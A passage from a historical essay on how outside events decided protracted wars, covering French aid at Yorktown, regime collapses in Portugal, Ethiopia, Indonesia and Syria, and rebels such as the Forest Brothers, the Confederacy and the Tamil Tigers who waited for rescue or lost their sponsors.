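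The timing of de Grasse's voyage mattered even more to the victory of 1781. A British squadron of 14 ships under Admiral Hood looked into the Chesapeake on 25 August, found no French fleet there and sailed on to New York. De Grasse arrived five days later. Even if Hood had waited or the French had arrived slightly earlier, Cornwallis might not have been saved, because Hood would have been badly outnumbered. The British would have needed many more ships from the Caribbean. Their commander there, Admiral Rodney, had assumed that de Grasse would send part of his fleet home to escort merchant ships. De Grasse instead made the merchants wait and took every warship he could. The French advantage in numbers therefore came from his bold decision and Rodney's wrong assumption, and owed little to the weather.

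The allies had less room for error at the other end of de Grasse's voyage. He had promised to stay only until 15 October, two days before Cornwallis asked for terms, and Washington had to persuade him to stay longer. A British relief fleet with about 7,000 troops left New York on the day of the surrender and arrived off the bay five days later. If the allies had begun the siege two or three weeks later, or if de Grasse had left on 15 October, Cornwallis might have escaped by sea.

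The storm at Yorktown was much less important. On the night of 16 October Cornwallis tried to move his army across the York River to Gloucester Point and break out to the north. The first boats got across, but a violent squall scattered the rest and he gave up. On a calm night he might have landed most of his fit men by morning, but he would have had to leave behind his sick, heavy guns and stores. He would then have had to defeat the French and Virginian troops blockading Gloucester, find horses and food, and march several hundred miles through hostile country to New York with Washington in pursuit. A few thousand men might have got away, but Britain would still have suffered a serious defeat.

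Bad weather hurt both sides. A storm off Rhode Island in 1778 wrecked an allied campaign, and *George Washington to Baron von Steuben* (1781) reports that another severely damaged the British fleet there. People tend to remember the storms that helped the winner. After Yorktown, Washington ordered a service of thanks for the "astonishing interpositions of Providence". In an eight-year war, each side was bound to have some good weather when it needed it.

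### Could the Americans have won without France?

*Strange Bedfellows* says almost every historian of the Revolution considers independence a "pipe dream" without French aid and intervention. History News Network argues more cautiously that without France the Americans might not have won at all, or not by 1783. The difference matters because showing that France shortened the war takes much less evidence than showing that it decided who would win.

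The opposing view, that Britain could not conquer America even if France stayed out, dates from the start of the war. In 1775 Edward Harvey, the adjutant general of the British army, thought it a wild idea to conquer America by land. In November 1777 the former prime minister Lord Chatham told the House of Lords, "You cannot conquer America." At that point news of Saratoga had not reached London, and France was still officially neutral.

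People who share Chatham's view can point to how little the British gained from capturing cities. They took New York in 1776, Philadelphia in 1777 and Charleston in 1780, but the rebels still governed most of the country. Barna cites the historian John Shy's finding that the American militia, though weak in large battles, was good at suppressing loyalists and keeping political control once the main armies had moved on. British troops could rarely protect their supporters for long. The troops also depended on supplies from across the Atlantic and were often as cold and hungry as the Americans. In 1780 their commander in New York, Henry Clinton, partly blamed a lack of powder for his inactivity, and his troops even stopped firing salutes.

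These are good reasons to doubt that Britain could have garrisoned thirteen colonies for decades. To win, though, it only needed enough Americans to decide that independence was no longer worth fighting for, and there were signs of this by 1781. Washington complained in February that people of every political opinion were trading with the British in New York, including patriots who would have shuddered at the idea two or three years earlier. British officials had restored civil government in Georgia. In the south, the American general Nathanael Greene wrote to Washington on 1 May that he was "much afraid these States must fall never to rise again", in a letter printed in American Battlefield Trust's *We fight get beat and fight again*.

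The answer also depends on which part of French help is missing. Without any imported powder, the Americans would almost certainly have had to stop fighting large campaigns in 1776 or 1777. Without only the French government's help, they could probably have kept a smaller war going at that stage, because Dutch, Spanish and French merchants wanted to sell to them. But they would have struggled to pay for as much as Beaumarchais shipped on credit, and might not have beaten Burgoyne.

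If France had kept sending arms but never entered the war, Britain could have concentrated its army and navy on America after 1777. Without a large fleet on their side, the Americans could hardly have trapped an army on the coast, and they would have been very unlikely to win full independence by 1783. They might have outlasted the British anyway, since the war was expensive and increasingly unpopular in Britain. But Washington's army nearly fell apart in 1781 even with French support, and without that support it would probably have collapsed sooner. A compromise that gave the colonies control of their own taxes within the empire seems at least as likely as either a British conquest or an American victory. Britain offered something close to that in 1778, though it did so because of Saratoga and the threat from France.

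If de Grasse's fleet alone had been absent, Cornwallis could have left Yorktown by sea. The allies would still have had Rochambeau's army and French money, and Britain would still have been fighting France, Spain and the Dutch. The most likely result is a longer war, possibly ending with Britain keeping some of the south.

The hardest claim to defend is that the colonies would never have become independent without France. They had about two and a half million people in 1775, and their population was doubling roughly every 25 years. Even if they had lost the war, Britain would have faced a larger and resentful population a generation later, and other wars between Britain and France would have given the colonists new chances to break away. French entry was therefore probably necessary for independence by 1783, but perhaps not for eventual independence. Later independence might have come on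 very different terms, and most signers of the Declaration would not have lived to see it.

### What Washington's caution contributed

French ships and money were useful only because the Americans still had an army when the aid arrived. After the defeat on Long Island, Washington told Congress that the war should be defensive and he should avoid a major battle unless forced into one. The Americans held two forts on the Delaware River until late 1777. Washington told Congress that if the forts had fallen earlier, he would have had to fight a major battle before his reinforcements arrived, and would probably have lost it.

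Washington did not always follow his own advice. In November 1776 he let nearly 3,000 men stay too long in Fort Washington on Manhattan, and the British captured them. He attacked at Trenton and Princeton that winter, when his army was dwindling and needed a success to attract recruits. In 1777 he fought two large battles near Philadelphia and lost both. But he usually left his army a way to retreat, and after 1778 he fought no major battle in the north.

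Delay hurt Washington more than it had hurt Fabius, whose soldiers were well supplied. Washington's men could go hungry even when they avoided the British, so each year of waiting made the army less likely to be lost in battle but more likely to dissolve. By January 1781 dissolution was the greater danger. Washington's caution had given France enough time to enter the war, but it did not provide the money to pay his soldiers.

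American resistance also helped put Cornwallis within de Grasse's reach. Greene summed up his southern campaign as "We fight get beat and fight again". In March 1781 Cornwallis beat him at Guilford Courthouse in North Carolina but lost about a quarter of his army, then withdrew to the coast to recover. From there he chose to march into Virginia rather than follow Greene back into South Carolina.

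## Wars ended by the collapse of the stronger power or its patron

The Americans won after another great power joined the war on their side. Other weak sides have won because their opponent's government fell, or because foreign states stopped propping it up. In the four cases below, the rebels had already been at war for more than ten years when this happened.

| | Guinea-Bissau, 1974 | Ethiopia and Eritrea, 1991 | East Timor, 1999 | Syria, 2024 |
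|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the war | 11 years | 30 years | 24 years | 13 years |
| Weak side a year before victory | Stalemate, but with its own proclaimed state | Held most of Eritrea and Tigray | A few hundred guerrillas | Held most of one province |
| Event | Army coup in Lisbon | End of Soviet arms supplies | Fall of President Suharto | Assad's allies busy or weakened |
| Main cause | Officers weary of colonial war | Soviet reform and Ethiopian defeats | Asian financial crisis | Wars in Ukraine and Lebanon |
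| Time to victory | Under 5 months | About 20 months | About 16 months | 12 days from the start of the offensive |
| War's part in causing the event | Large | Considerable | Small | Small, though it had worn down Assad's army |

### Portugal's coup of 1974

By the early 1970s Portugal had spent about a decade fighting nationalist guerrillas in Angola, Mozambique and Portuguese Guinea, now Guinea-Bissau. The rebels in Portuguese Guinea, the poorest of the three territories, were the most successful. They belonged to the PAIGC, a party led by Amílcar Cabral, and fought mainly from bases in neighbouring Guinea and Senegal. According to the CIA's *Portuguese Guinea* (1972), they had tied down a sizeable Portuguese force in a war that "seemed stalemated". Portugal gained little from the territory but feared that a defeat there would encourage the rebels in Angola and Mozambique.

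Assassins killed Cabral in January 1973. The CIA's *Prospects for Portuguese Guinea*, written that March, described his death as a serious disruption to the plan for independence. But the party recovered quickly, and on 24 September it proclaimed an independent republic inside the territory. The State Department's *Intelligence Note RAAN–27* suggested that plentiful Soviet weapons, including anti-aircraft missiles, might have encouraged this step, and predicted that most African states would recognise the new republic.

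In the same month, junior Portuguese officers formed the Captains' Movement. They first protested about their own treatment and later sought an end to the colonial wars (Skórzyński 2025). Career officers resented a recent decree that gave conscript officers a quick route to regular commissions. The army needed the extra officers for the wars, so the wars were partly responsible for even this narrow grievance. The government was determined to keep fighting, and on 25 April 1974 the captains overthrew it, ending 48 years of dictatorship.

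The coup did not guarantee independence. Portugal's new leader, General António de Spínola, had governed Portuguese Guinea and wanted to keep the colonies in a kind of commonwealth. The CIA's *The Coup in Portugal* judged that the guerrillas would not accept this in the end and doubted that Spínola had a real solution. Officers in Guinea largely settled the matter themselves. Duarte, in *Os Militares Portugueses na Guiné-Bissau*, finds that they negotiated almost without interference from Lisbon and withdrew quickly, leaving unprotected the Africans who had fought for Portugal. Portugal recognised Guinea-Bissau that September.

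This is the clearest induced event of the four, and the PAIGC deserves much of the credit for it. Its guerrillas had helped exhaust the officers, and it had proclaimed a state, already recognised by many governments, to which the officers could hand over power. But the party was also lucky that the Portuguese army had a habit of intervening in politics, which *The deep roots of the Carnation Revolution* traces back to the early nineteenth century. An army without that habit might have complained but kept fighting.

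Mozambique and Angola became independent in 1975, after the 1974 coup in Portugal. The Angolan guerrillas had done less than the Mozambican guerrillas to bring about the coup, since their movements were divided and the fighting in Angola had died down by 1974. For the Angolans, the coup was closer to an outside event.

### Ethiopia and Eritrea in 1991

Eritrea, a former Italian colony on the Red Sea, lost its self-government within Ethiopia in 1962, and a revolt that had begun the year before grew into a long war. By the 1980s the Eritrean People's Liberation Front (EPLF) dominated the rebellion. In neighbouring Tigray province, the Tigrayan People's Liberation Front (TPLF) was fighting the same government but did not seek to secede. In 1989 the TPLF became the core of a wider alliance, the Ethiopian People's Revolutionary Democratic Front (EPRDF).

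The Eritreans had nearly won once before. In the winter of 1977–78 they held almost everything outside the capital, Asmara, and the port of Massawa. But Ethiopia's military ruler, Mengistu Haile Mariam, had just gained the Soviet Union as a patron. In *Eritrean Options and Ethiopia's Future*, Henze (1989) attributes the rebels' defeat to Soviet air and naval bombardment and to feuds among the rebels. Mengistu's army then retook 90 per cent of Eritrea with Soviet equipment, advice and air cover.

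Ten years later the rebels beat that army while it was still receiving Soviet arms. In March 1988 the EPLF overran its northern command at Afabet. Human Rights Watch's *The Road to Asmara* puts the army's losses at 50 tanks and more than 15,000 soldiers killed, wounded, captured or dispersed, and treats the battle as the turning point of the war. In February 1989 the TPLF, with Eritrean help, routed another large force at Enda Selassie. By the end of that month, according to Human Rights Watch's *Armed Decision*, the government had only one small garrison left in Tigray.

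A few weeks after Afabet, Soviet leaders met to discuss Mengistu's request for more weapons. Wilkins, in *To the Last Bullet*, quotes their chief of staff, Marshal Akhromeyev, calling Mengistu's military position "catastrophically hopeless". An adviser argued that more arms would only encourage Mengistu to try to solve everything by force. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, agreed to limit aid and press for negotiations, and Wilkins dates the end of all arms supplies to September 1989. The cutoff may have been more gradual, since deliveries already scheduled for that year went ahead. Country Studies estimates total Soviet military aid at up to $13 billion between 1977 and 1990.

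The rebels were partly responsible for the Soviet withdrawal from Ethiopia, because they made further support for Mengistu look futile. But Gorbachev also wanted to save money and improve relations with the United States, and the Ethiopian famine of 1984–85 had already made Soviet officials doubt their ally. The withdrawal was part of the end of the Cold War, which no African guerrilla movement controlled.

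Country Studies' *The Demise of the Military Government*, from the US Library of Congress, gives roughly equal weight to a failed coup in May 1989. Ethiopian generals tried to remove Mengistu a few hours after he left for East Germany, and the army command in Asmara supported them and proposed talks with the EPLF. Mengistu hurried home and purged the plotters, losing many of his most experienced commanders. Whole units later joined the rebels with their weapons. As in Portugal, officers turned on a ruler who would not end a losing war, but in Ethiopia the coup's failure helped the rebels.

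More Soviet weapons would probably not have saved Mengistu. The rebels captured so many Soviet arms that the EPLF boasted of receiving its weapons from Moscow "through the Ethiopian army". The Ethiopian army was larger and better equipped than its opponents when it was defeated in 1988 and 1989. Tareke (2004), in *From Af Abet to Shire*, blames those defeats on dissension in the ranks, political meddling and loss of will, and also credits the rebels' skill and determination.

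Direct Soviet intervention might have made more difference, as it had in 1978 under Leonid Brezhnev. The rebels' greatest piece of luck may therefore have been Gorbachev's unwillingness to intervene again. Mengistu looked for new suppliers, but none could replace the Soviet Union. Israel, which wanted him to let Ethiopian Jews emigrate, reportedly sent 30,000 rifles in March 1991 but refused him cluster bombs and napalm.

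The EPLF took Massawa in February 1990 and besieged Asmara. Early in 1991 the EPRDF launched three offensives in quick succession, and by mid-May little but fleeing troops stood between its fighters and the capital, Addis Ababa. Mengistu flew into exile on 21 May. The garrison of 120,000 in Asmara surrendered three days later, and EPRDF troops entered Addis Ababa on the night of 27 May. Eritreans voted for independence in 1993.

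The Soviet withdrawal came after the rebels had destroyed much of the army opposing them. It probably hastened their victory and made it more complete, but the case that they needed it is weaker than the case that the Chinese Communists needed Japan's invasion.

### East Timor in 1999

Portugal's coup, which freed Guinea-Bissau, was a disaster for East Timor, another Portuguese colony. As the Portuguese prepared to leave, the territory's two main parties fought a short civil war in August 1975. The winner, Fretilin, had governed for only a few months when Indonesia invaded.

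Fretilin's strategy of protracted people's war failed. Centro Nacional Chega!'s *Perlawanan* (2025), the truth commission's account of the resistance, describes how the Indonesian army destroyed Fretilin's bases in 1978 and 1979. The movement lost several leaders and abandoned the strategy. Its armed wing, Falintil, reorganised after 1987, but by the late 1990s it had only hundreds of fighters and no prospect of driving out the Indonesian army.

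The resistance relied increasingly on secret civilian groups in the towns and on diplomacy abroad. In November 1991 Indonesian soldiers fired on demonstrators in the capital, Dili, and foreign journalists got film of the massacre out of the country. Carlos Belo, a Timorese bishop, and José Ramos-Horta, the resistance's best-known envoy, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1996. Portugal kept raising the issue at the United Nations, which had never recognised Indonesia's annexation.

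None of this moved Suharto, Indonesia's president since the 1960s. Then the Asian financial crisis of 1997 wrecked the Indonesian economy, and he resigned in May 1998. According to the Peace Agreements Database, secession became possible with his fall; until then, foreign governments had feared for Indonesia's unity. A ZNetwork report from Dili that summer called the crisis and his removal the best thing to happen to East Timor in 23 years. It argued that the new government had to look serious about reform to win back foreign lenders. The Timorese had almost no part in causing the crisis, so Suharto's fall was very largely independent of them.

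The East Timorese resistance still needed more than Suharto's fall. His successor, B. J. Habibie, offered East Timor autonomy but not independence. Green Left's *East Timor* reported in 1998 that Habibie's government would not let Xanana Gusmão, the jailed leader of the resistance, take part in negotiations. But on 27 January 1999 the government announced that it would consider granting independence. In a referendum that August, 78 per cent of voters rejected autonomy within Indonesia.

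Militias with Indonesian army support then killed more than a thousand people and burned much of the country. Falintil kept its fighters in their camps, which made it harder for the army to present the killing as a civil war. Foreign governments put heavy pressure on Indonesia, which still depended on their loans, and Australian-led troops began to land on 20 September. The financial crisis had therefore helped the Timorese by bringing down Suharto and by making his successor more vulnerable to pressure.

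Diplomacy probably explains why the crisis led to a vote in East Timor. Separatists in two other Indonesian regions, Aceh and West Papua, went through the same crisis without getting a referendum on independence. The United Nations treated both regions as part of Indonesia, but it was already holding talks with Indonesia and Portugal about East Timor's future. Habibie could therefore use an existing process, and foreign governments had a legal reason to insist that Indonesia honor the result. The comparison isn't perfect, because East Timor was also small and poor, and Indonesia had less to lose by giving it up than by giving up Aceh, which had natural gas.

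The same diplomacy had changed very little in East Timor in the previous 23 years. In the model's terms, the envoys had given a militarily defeated movement a high capacity to exploit an outside event, but they had to wait for one. They also deserve some credit for Habibie's offer, since East Timor had become an expensive embarrassment for Indonesia. Falintil contributed mainly by surviving, because continued armed resistance made it harder to treat the annexation as settled.

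### Syria in 2024

At the end of 2023 Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president, appeared to have survived the civil war that began in 2011. Russian aircraft, Iranian forces and fighters from the Iran-backed Lebanese militia Hezbollah had helped him retake the main cities. The Arab League had readmitted his government that May. The strongest remaining rebel group was Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist organisation that had broken with al-Qaeda and ran most of Idlib province in the north-west.

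On 27 November 2024 Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) and its allies advanced on Aleppo, Syria's second city, and took it within days. Hama and Homs fell next, and on 8 December the rebels entered Damascus and Bashar al-Assad fled.

Assad's allies did little to stop the HTS offensive. The Jerusalem Post explains that Russia was too deeply engaged in Ukraine to send enough aircraft, while Israel had severely weakened Hezbollah and was keeping Iran occupied. The offensive began on the day a ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah took effect. HTS had caused none of these wars, so it was lucky that they left Assad with so little help.

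New Lines' *The Backstory Behind the Fall of Aleppo* (2024) also describes the rebels as benefiting from neighbouring conflicts. It points out that they did in under a week what larger and better-supplied rebel forces had never managed. This could be evidence of luck, since the earlier forces had faced Assad when his allies were much stronger, or of skill, since those forces had also been badly divided.

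HTS had certainly prepared. In a War on the Rocks article, Zelin (2024), a specialist in jihadist groups, follows its work in Idlib through the speeches of its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, then known as Abu Mohammed al-Jawlani. In 2020 he told displaced Syrians that HTS was not a "big state" and had limited means to help them. In May 2021 he told tribal leaders that the current stage was one of "preparation and institution building". HTS ran a civilian administration in Idlib, which later gave it a model for governing the places it captured.

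In two interviews soon after the victory, the group's military commander, Abu Hassan al-Hamwi, described long preparation. He told Maucourant Atallah (2024) that HTS had spent nearly four years preparing, with training, new tactics and a secret drone unit. He told The Guardian that it had also set up a joint war room with rebels in the south so that they could eventually surround Damascus from both directions. A victorious commander has reason to make events look planned, but al-Sharaa's 2021 remark supports his account, and a drone unit takes more than a week to build and train.

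Al-Hamwi said that planning for the offensive itself began about a year before its launch. Russia was fighting in Ukraine by then, but Hezbollah did not suffer its worst losses until the autumn of 2024. HTS therefore seems to have started preparing before it knew how good its opportunity would be.

A 2025 analysis in Just Security attributes the victory to the rebels' evolution and patient planning as well as to the weakness of the regime and its backers. Both factors mattered, but they probably affected different parts of the result. HTS's preparation helps explain why it could take Aleppo and why it, rather than another faction, came to lead the country. However well it had trained in Idlib, though, it probably could not have reached Damascus in twelve days if Assad's allies had been strong.

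The Syrian army's weakness was more clearly a result of the war, which over thirteen years had impoverished the state and left many soldiers with little reason to fight. HTS had done only part of that damage, since many other groups had fought Assad, and some no longer existed when he fell.

### What people expected at the time

All four collapses had causes that observers could see years in advance, though their timing was much harder to predict. Portugal was poor and fighting three colonial wars, Mengistu's army was losing, and Assad depended on foreign forces.

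American officials thought white rule in southern Africa was secure. *What We Want from the Review Group on Southern Africa Today*, a briefing for President Nixon's review of policy in the region, advised that "violence won't bring change" because whites had control. A few years before the Portuguese coup, the State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Portugal* more accurately said that Portugal might go on containing the rebellions but that the long conflict would continue to drain it. The airgram described the pressure on Portugal well but did not suggest that the army would rebel.

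The Americans were also talking to the wrong officers. Revista IDEES's *The United States, the CIA and 25 April 1974* explains that the defence attaché in Lisbon got his information from senior Portuguese commanders, so military intelligence in Washington heard nothing about the junior officers' protests. Better spies might have learned more, but plotters try hard to hide the date of a coup, and a plot that many people can predict is likely to fail. The PAIGC didn't need to predict the coup, because proclaiming a republic and seeking recognition made sense whether or not the government in Lisbon fell.

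In September 1989 Henze correctly forecast the direction of the war in Eritrea, but his suggestion that the EPLF might take Asmara in 1989 or early 1990 was more than a year too early. He also saw no evidence that the Soviet Union was considering a pullout, although Wilkins dates the end of Soviet arms supplies to that same month. Mengistu seems to have been slow to accept the change. In November 1990 he was still asking Soviet diplomats whether relations between the two countries had a future.

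When Mengistu fled in the last week of the war, a State Department official remarked that "it's still the same government" and could not say how the rebels would react, according to press reports reproduced in Plaut (2021). That government lost the capital within a week. CIA analysts had judged the situation better in *Growing Risk to Ethiopian Jews* (1991), dated 23 April, where they warned that the regime might collapse and reported that the TPLF planned to bring this about by cutting the capital's supply lines. But by then the rebels were already closing in on Addis Ababa.

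Habibie's announcement about East Timor "surprised the world", according to a 1999 article hosted by Langara College. Many Timorese had hoped for independence throughout the occupation, but few can have expected an Indonesian president to offer them a choice within eight months of Suharto's fall.

The rebel offensive in Syria overturned the long-held view that the war was in a stalemate, according to Michigan Public's *Who are the rebels who have toppled the regime in Syria?* (2024). Al Majalla's *From jihadists to Syria's new rulers, HTS's evolution explained* reports that the attack on Aleppo surprised everyone, including the Syrian army. The rebels may also have been surprised by their success. New Lines opens its account by saying that Aleppo "was never meant to fall", and HTS named its operation "deterring aggression", which suits a limited attack better than a march on the capital.

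One remark suggests that al-Sharaa expected more. Zelin reports that in April 2024 al-Sharaa told senior members of HTS that they might soon celebrate Eid al-Fitr, the feast at the end of Ramadan, in Aleppo and Damascus. By the next Eid, in March 2025, he was president of Syria. Zelin, writing after Aleppo had fallen but before Damascus did, took the remark as a sign that al-Sharaa had a plan. It may have been, but rebel leaders often promise their followers victory, and journalists have little reason to look up the promises of those who lost.

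The TPLF and HTS came closest to predicting when their opponents would fall because they were strong enough to choose when to attack. The PAIGC and the Timorese resistance could only prepare for a decision others would make in Lisbon or Jakarta.

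## Those who waited for a rescue that never came

The East Timorese resistance waited more than 20 years for a change in Jakarta, which eventually came. Other weak sides had equally good reasons to expect help from events abroad but lost their wars. Some were still waiting when the enemy destroyed them, while others already had foreign help and lost it when an outside event favoured the enemy.

### The Forest Brothers

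The Soviet Union annexed Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia in 1940, lost them to Germany a year later and began to reconquer them in 1944. Thousands of people went into the forests to fight the returning Soviet authorities and became known as the Forest Brothers. The strongest movement was in Lithuania, which had about 30,000 active fighters by the spring of 1945, according to *The Partisan Movement in Postwar Lithuania* (Vardys, 1969).

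They expected a war between the Western powers and the Soviet Union. At first most Lithuanians thought the Germans would overthrow Hitler, make peace with Britain and the United States, and join them in driving the Soviets back. When Germany surrendered, they hoped for an American invasion instead. Many also trusted the Atlantic Charter, a 1941 declaration in which Roosevelt and Churchill supported the right of nations to govern themselves. The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Unknown War* notes that partisans could often recite the Charter but knew nothing of what the Western leaders had agreed with Stalin in 1945.

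Recent history encouraged them. When Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941, an estimated 100,000 Lithuanians rebelled, and they already held most towns when German troops arrived. The Germans soon dispersed the rebels' government, but people remembered how quickly Soviet rule had collapsed under an invasion from the west.

The partisans' leaders correctly expected Stalin's alliance with the West to break up, but they wrongly assumed that this would lead to war. In March 1947 President Truman promised to help Greece and Turkey resist communism, and a partisan newspaper quoted in *Cold War Lithuania* (Reklaitis, 2007) declared that the final stage of preparation for war was under way. But neither Britain nor the United States intended to fight. American policy was to stop Soviet power from spreading further, and the Soviet Union already controlled Lithuania.

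This mistake affected how the partisans fought. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence's *War after War* (2022) dates their biggest battles to the period before mid-1946, when they were hoping for Western support and willing to fight in the open. According to HistoryNet, units of up to 200 men attacked better-armed Soviet troops with years of combat experience. Vardys gives several reasons for these tactics, including the leaders' military background, but the first is that the partisans thought Soviet rule was temporary. Because they overestimated the chance of rescue arriving soon, they accepted a much higher risk of defeat than they could sustain. Active fighters survived two years on average.

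In 1946 a new umbrella organisation urged the partisans to give up violence and save their strength. Their leaders rejected the plan in January 1947, partly because they refused to be a mere home army for politicians abroad. They did not know that Juozas Markulis, a doctor who had helped to found the organisation, was a Soviet agent, as Reklaitis found in Soviet secret police files. Fewer attacks would have suited the Soviet authorities, but the advice may still have been good. An envoy from the Lithuanian exiles was also telling partisans to save themselves for the war they expected.

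In the summer of 1947 couriers returned to the Lithuanian partisans with news that no help was coming. The ranks thinned, and the survivors fell into a despair new to the movement. In May 1948 the Soviet authorities set out to deport 12,134 families, about 48,000 people, to Siberia. They also forced farmers into collectives, which deprived the partisans of the private farms where they had found food and shelter. Organised resistance was over by 1952, after eight years. A Communist historian in Vilnius put the partisan dead at about 20,000, and Lithuanian nationalist sources put them at 30,000.

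Some Western help did reach the partisans, but it made little difference. From the late 1940s British and American intelligence sent in Lithuanian exiles by boat and parachute. The British relied on Markulis as a contact, and in late 1948 Soviet agents captured another of their main contacts and apparently turned him too. Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer who was spying for Moscow, may have betrayed other operations. None of the groups that landed survived more than a year.

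The movements in Estonia and Latvia were smaller and ended in much the same way. Communist Crimes' *Resistance to the Soviet regime in Estonia 1940-1991* attributes the decline of the Estonian partisans to their loss of hope for foreign help, the deportations and the loss of the farms. The last known Forest Brother in Estonia held out until 1978, according to Eesti Elu, an Estonian newspaper in Canada.

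### The Confederacy

The Confederacy, formed by the eleven slave states that left the United States in 1860 and 1861, was much weaker than the North but did not need to conquer it. Its war was not protracted in the usual sense, because it did not avoid battle, but it could win by holding out until someone else made the North stop. Its leaders hoped that Britain and France would do so, and later that Northern voters would.

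The Confederates hoped that the need for cotton would bring Britain and France to their aid. The South supplied about three-quarters of the cotton used in British and French mills. In June 1861 the *Charleston Mercury*, quoted in *King Cotton*, promised that the South would bankrupt every cotton factory in both countries unless they recognised the Confederacy. But large harvests just before the war had left the mills well stocked. When a shortage came in 1862, manufacturers turned to India and Egypt, according to a Macmillan textbook. Britain was also trading war supplies to the North for grain.

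Confederate victories came much closer to bringing Britain in. In September 1862, after General Robert E. Lee had beaten a Northern army near Washington, the British prime minister, Lord Palmerston, and his foreign secretary, Lord John Russell, planned to propose a peace that would leave the South independent. If the North refused, they were ready to recognise the Confederacy. Lee had just invaded Maryland, and Palmerston decided to wait for another Northern defeat, but Northern troops stopped Lee at Antietam on 17 September. McPherson (2004), in *No Peace without Victory, 1861–1865*, quotes Palmerston as concluding that Britain must "continue to be lookers-on" until the war took a more decided turn.

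The historian Howard Jones thinks the danger to the North lasted longer. In *Union and Confederate Diplomacy During the Civil War*, he argues that Lincoln's proclamation freeing the slaves in rebel territory, which followed Antietam, at first made the British keener to intervene because they feared a race war. The cabinet turned down a French plan for joint intervention only in November, after the war secretary, George Cornewall Lewis, had circulated a 15,000-word memorandum against it. Lewis argued that Britain could recognise a country that had already won its independence, but recognising the Confederacy any earlier would mean joining its war.

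Jones suggests that Lee might have called off his invasion if he had known what ministers in London were discussing. Even so, an offer of mediation might not have saved the Confederacy. The Northern government had said it would refuse one, and Britain did not want to fight over the refusal.

According to Jones, the Confederates needed a decisive victory to win foreign recognition, but they needed the help that came with recognition to win such a victory. The American rebels of the 1770s had faced a similar problem, but France wanted Britain weakened and armed them before they had won a major victory. Britain in 1862 had no such quarrel with the North, and the Confederacy could offer it nothing worth going to war for.

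The Confederates later hoped that Lincoln would lose the election of November 1864. In March, General James Longstreet proposed marching into Kentucky to discourage the North. According to Emerging Civil War's *1860's Politics* (2016), he expected that Lincoln would then probably lose in the autumn and peace would follow in the spring. Confederate agents in Canada paid Northern newspapers and politicians who opposed the war. The Confederates would have partly caused Lincoln's defeat themselves, since the main reason for voters to reject him was the toll of fighting them.

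By August that defeat looked likely. The two main Northern armies had suffered 95,000 casualties since the spring without taking Richmond or Atlanta. On 23 August Lincoln wrote that his government would probably not be re-elected. The Democrats then adopted a platform calling for an end to the fighting. But on 3 September news reached Washington that General William Sherman had taken Atlanta, and the public mood changed almost at once. Lincoln won 55 per cent of the vote and 212 electors to 21, by Macmillan's figures. The Confederacy collapsed the following spring, after four years of war.

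The Confederates reasonably expected Lincoln's defeat, since Lincoln expected it too, but they may have been wrong about what it would bring. The Democratic candidate, General George McClellan, insisted that the South return to the Union before any peace. But many in his party wanted a ceasefire, and most people recognised that the North would be admitting failure if it asked for one. If he lost, Lincoln planned to use his last four months in office to win the war, and by the end of that time the Confederate armies were close to collapse anyway.

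In a letter of August 1864, quoted in the National Park Service's *Lincoln, Grant, and the 1864 Election*, the Northern commander, General Ulysses S. Grant, wrote that hopes of a peace candidate, or of a Northern revolt against conscription, were keeping the rebels together. If Grant was right, the prospect of rescue prolonged the war without changing its result.

### When a sponsor changes its mind

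A state that supplies or shelters a rebel movement, called a sponsor, can make the movement much harder to destroy. But the movement may then lose its war because of a decision its sponsor makes.

Greek Communist guerrillas fought their government from 1946 with help from Yugoslavia, Albania and Bulgaria, where they could retreat to rest and treat their wounded. In 1948 the Yugoslav leader, Tito, broke with Stalin in a dispute that was more about control of the Balkans than about Greece. The Greek party sided with Stalin, although he had already told the Yugoslavs that the Greek revolt should end. Tito reduced his help and in July 1949 closed Yugoslavia's border with Greece. In August about 50,000 government troops attacked the last strongholds in the northern mountains, which held at most 13,000 guerrillas, and the war was over by the end of the month.

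The guerrillas would probably have lost even with the border open, though not so soon. At their peak in mid-1948 they had about 26,000 fighters, while the government's forces grew to more than 230,000 with American money and equipment. The government had already cleared the south of the country by spring 1949. The guerrillas had also begun to defend territory in large units, which made them easier targets for the government's aircraft and artillery. They had little to do with Tito's quarrel with Stalin, but their party made its effects worse by siding with Stalin even though Tito was supplying them.

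The Iraqi Kurds were defeated more suddenly. Their leader, Mustafa Barzani, had fought one Iraqi government after another since 1961, with long truces. When fighting resumed in 1974, he relied on Iran for supplies, artillery and an open border. He also had secret help from the United States and Israel. On 6 March 1975 the Shah of Iran and Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, settled their countries' dispute in Algiers. Iraq accepted Iran's claim to share the Shatt al-Arab river, and Iran stopped helping the Kurds. Barzani gave up the fight within weeks, and more than 100,000 Kurds fled to Iran.

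The Shah supported the Iraqi Kurds to put pressure on Iraq. He had a Kurdish minority of his own and did not want them to win. The better Barzani's men fought, the more Iraq was willing to concede to him to be rid of them, so their success helped bring about the bargain that ruined them. George Washington's French allies also had their own quarrel with Britain, but they wanted the Americans to win independence.

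The Tamil Tigers depended less on any one government. From 1983 they fought for a separate state for Sri Lanka's Tamil minority, and for much of that time raised money from Tamils who had moved abroad. OODA Loop, a security website, puts collections in the 1990s at one to two million US dollars a month in Canada alone. Many gave willingly, but Human Rights Watch's *Funding the "Final War"* describes threats and violence against those who refused. The Tigers built up an army, a small navy and a few aircraft, and governed a large part of the north and east.

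Al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States in September 2001, though unrelated to Sri Lanka, made Western governments much less tolerant of armed groups that raised money on their soil. Canada banned the Tamil Tigers in April 2006 and the European Union in May, according to the International Institute for Counter-Terrorism's *Targeting LTTE's Global Network*. Human Rights Watch expected the Canadian ban to interrupt a significant source of revenue (*Sri Lanka Tamil Tigers Make Canadian Terrorist List*, 2006). Sri Lanka's army destroyed the Tigers in May 2009.

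IPS's *Four Years after a Tamil Defeat, the Diaspora Regroups* (2013) treats the Tigers' financial decline as a forerunner of their military defeat. But OODA Loop reports that donations fell during the 2002 and 2003 ceasefire talks and picked up again from 2004, well after the attacks in America. The Tigers also lost their eastern commander and thousands of fighters in a split in 2004, and the government greatly enlarged its army. The bans probably weakened the Tigers without deciding the war. The Tigers also partly brought the bans on themselves, because years of suicide bombings and assassinations had made it easy for foreign governments to call them terrorists.

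### Frederick's miracle and Roosevelt's death

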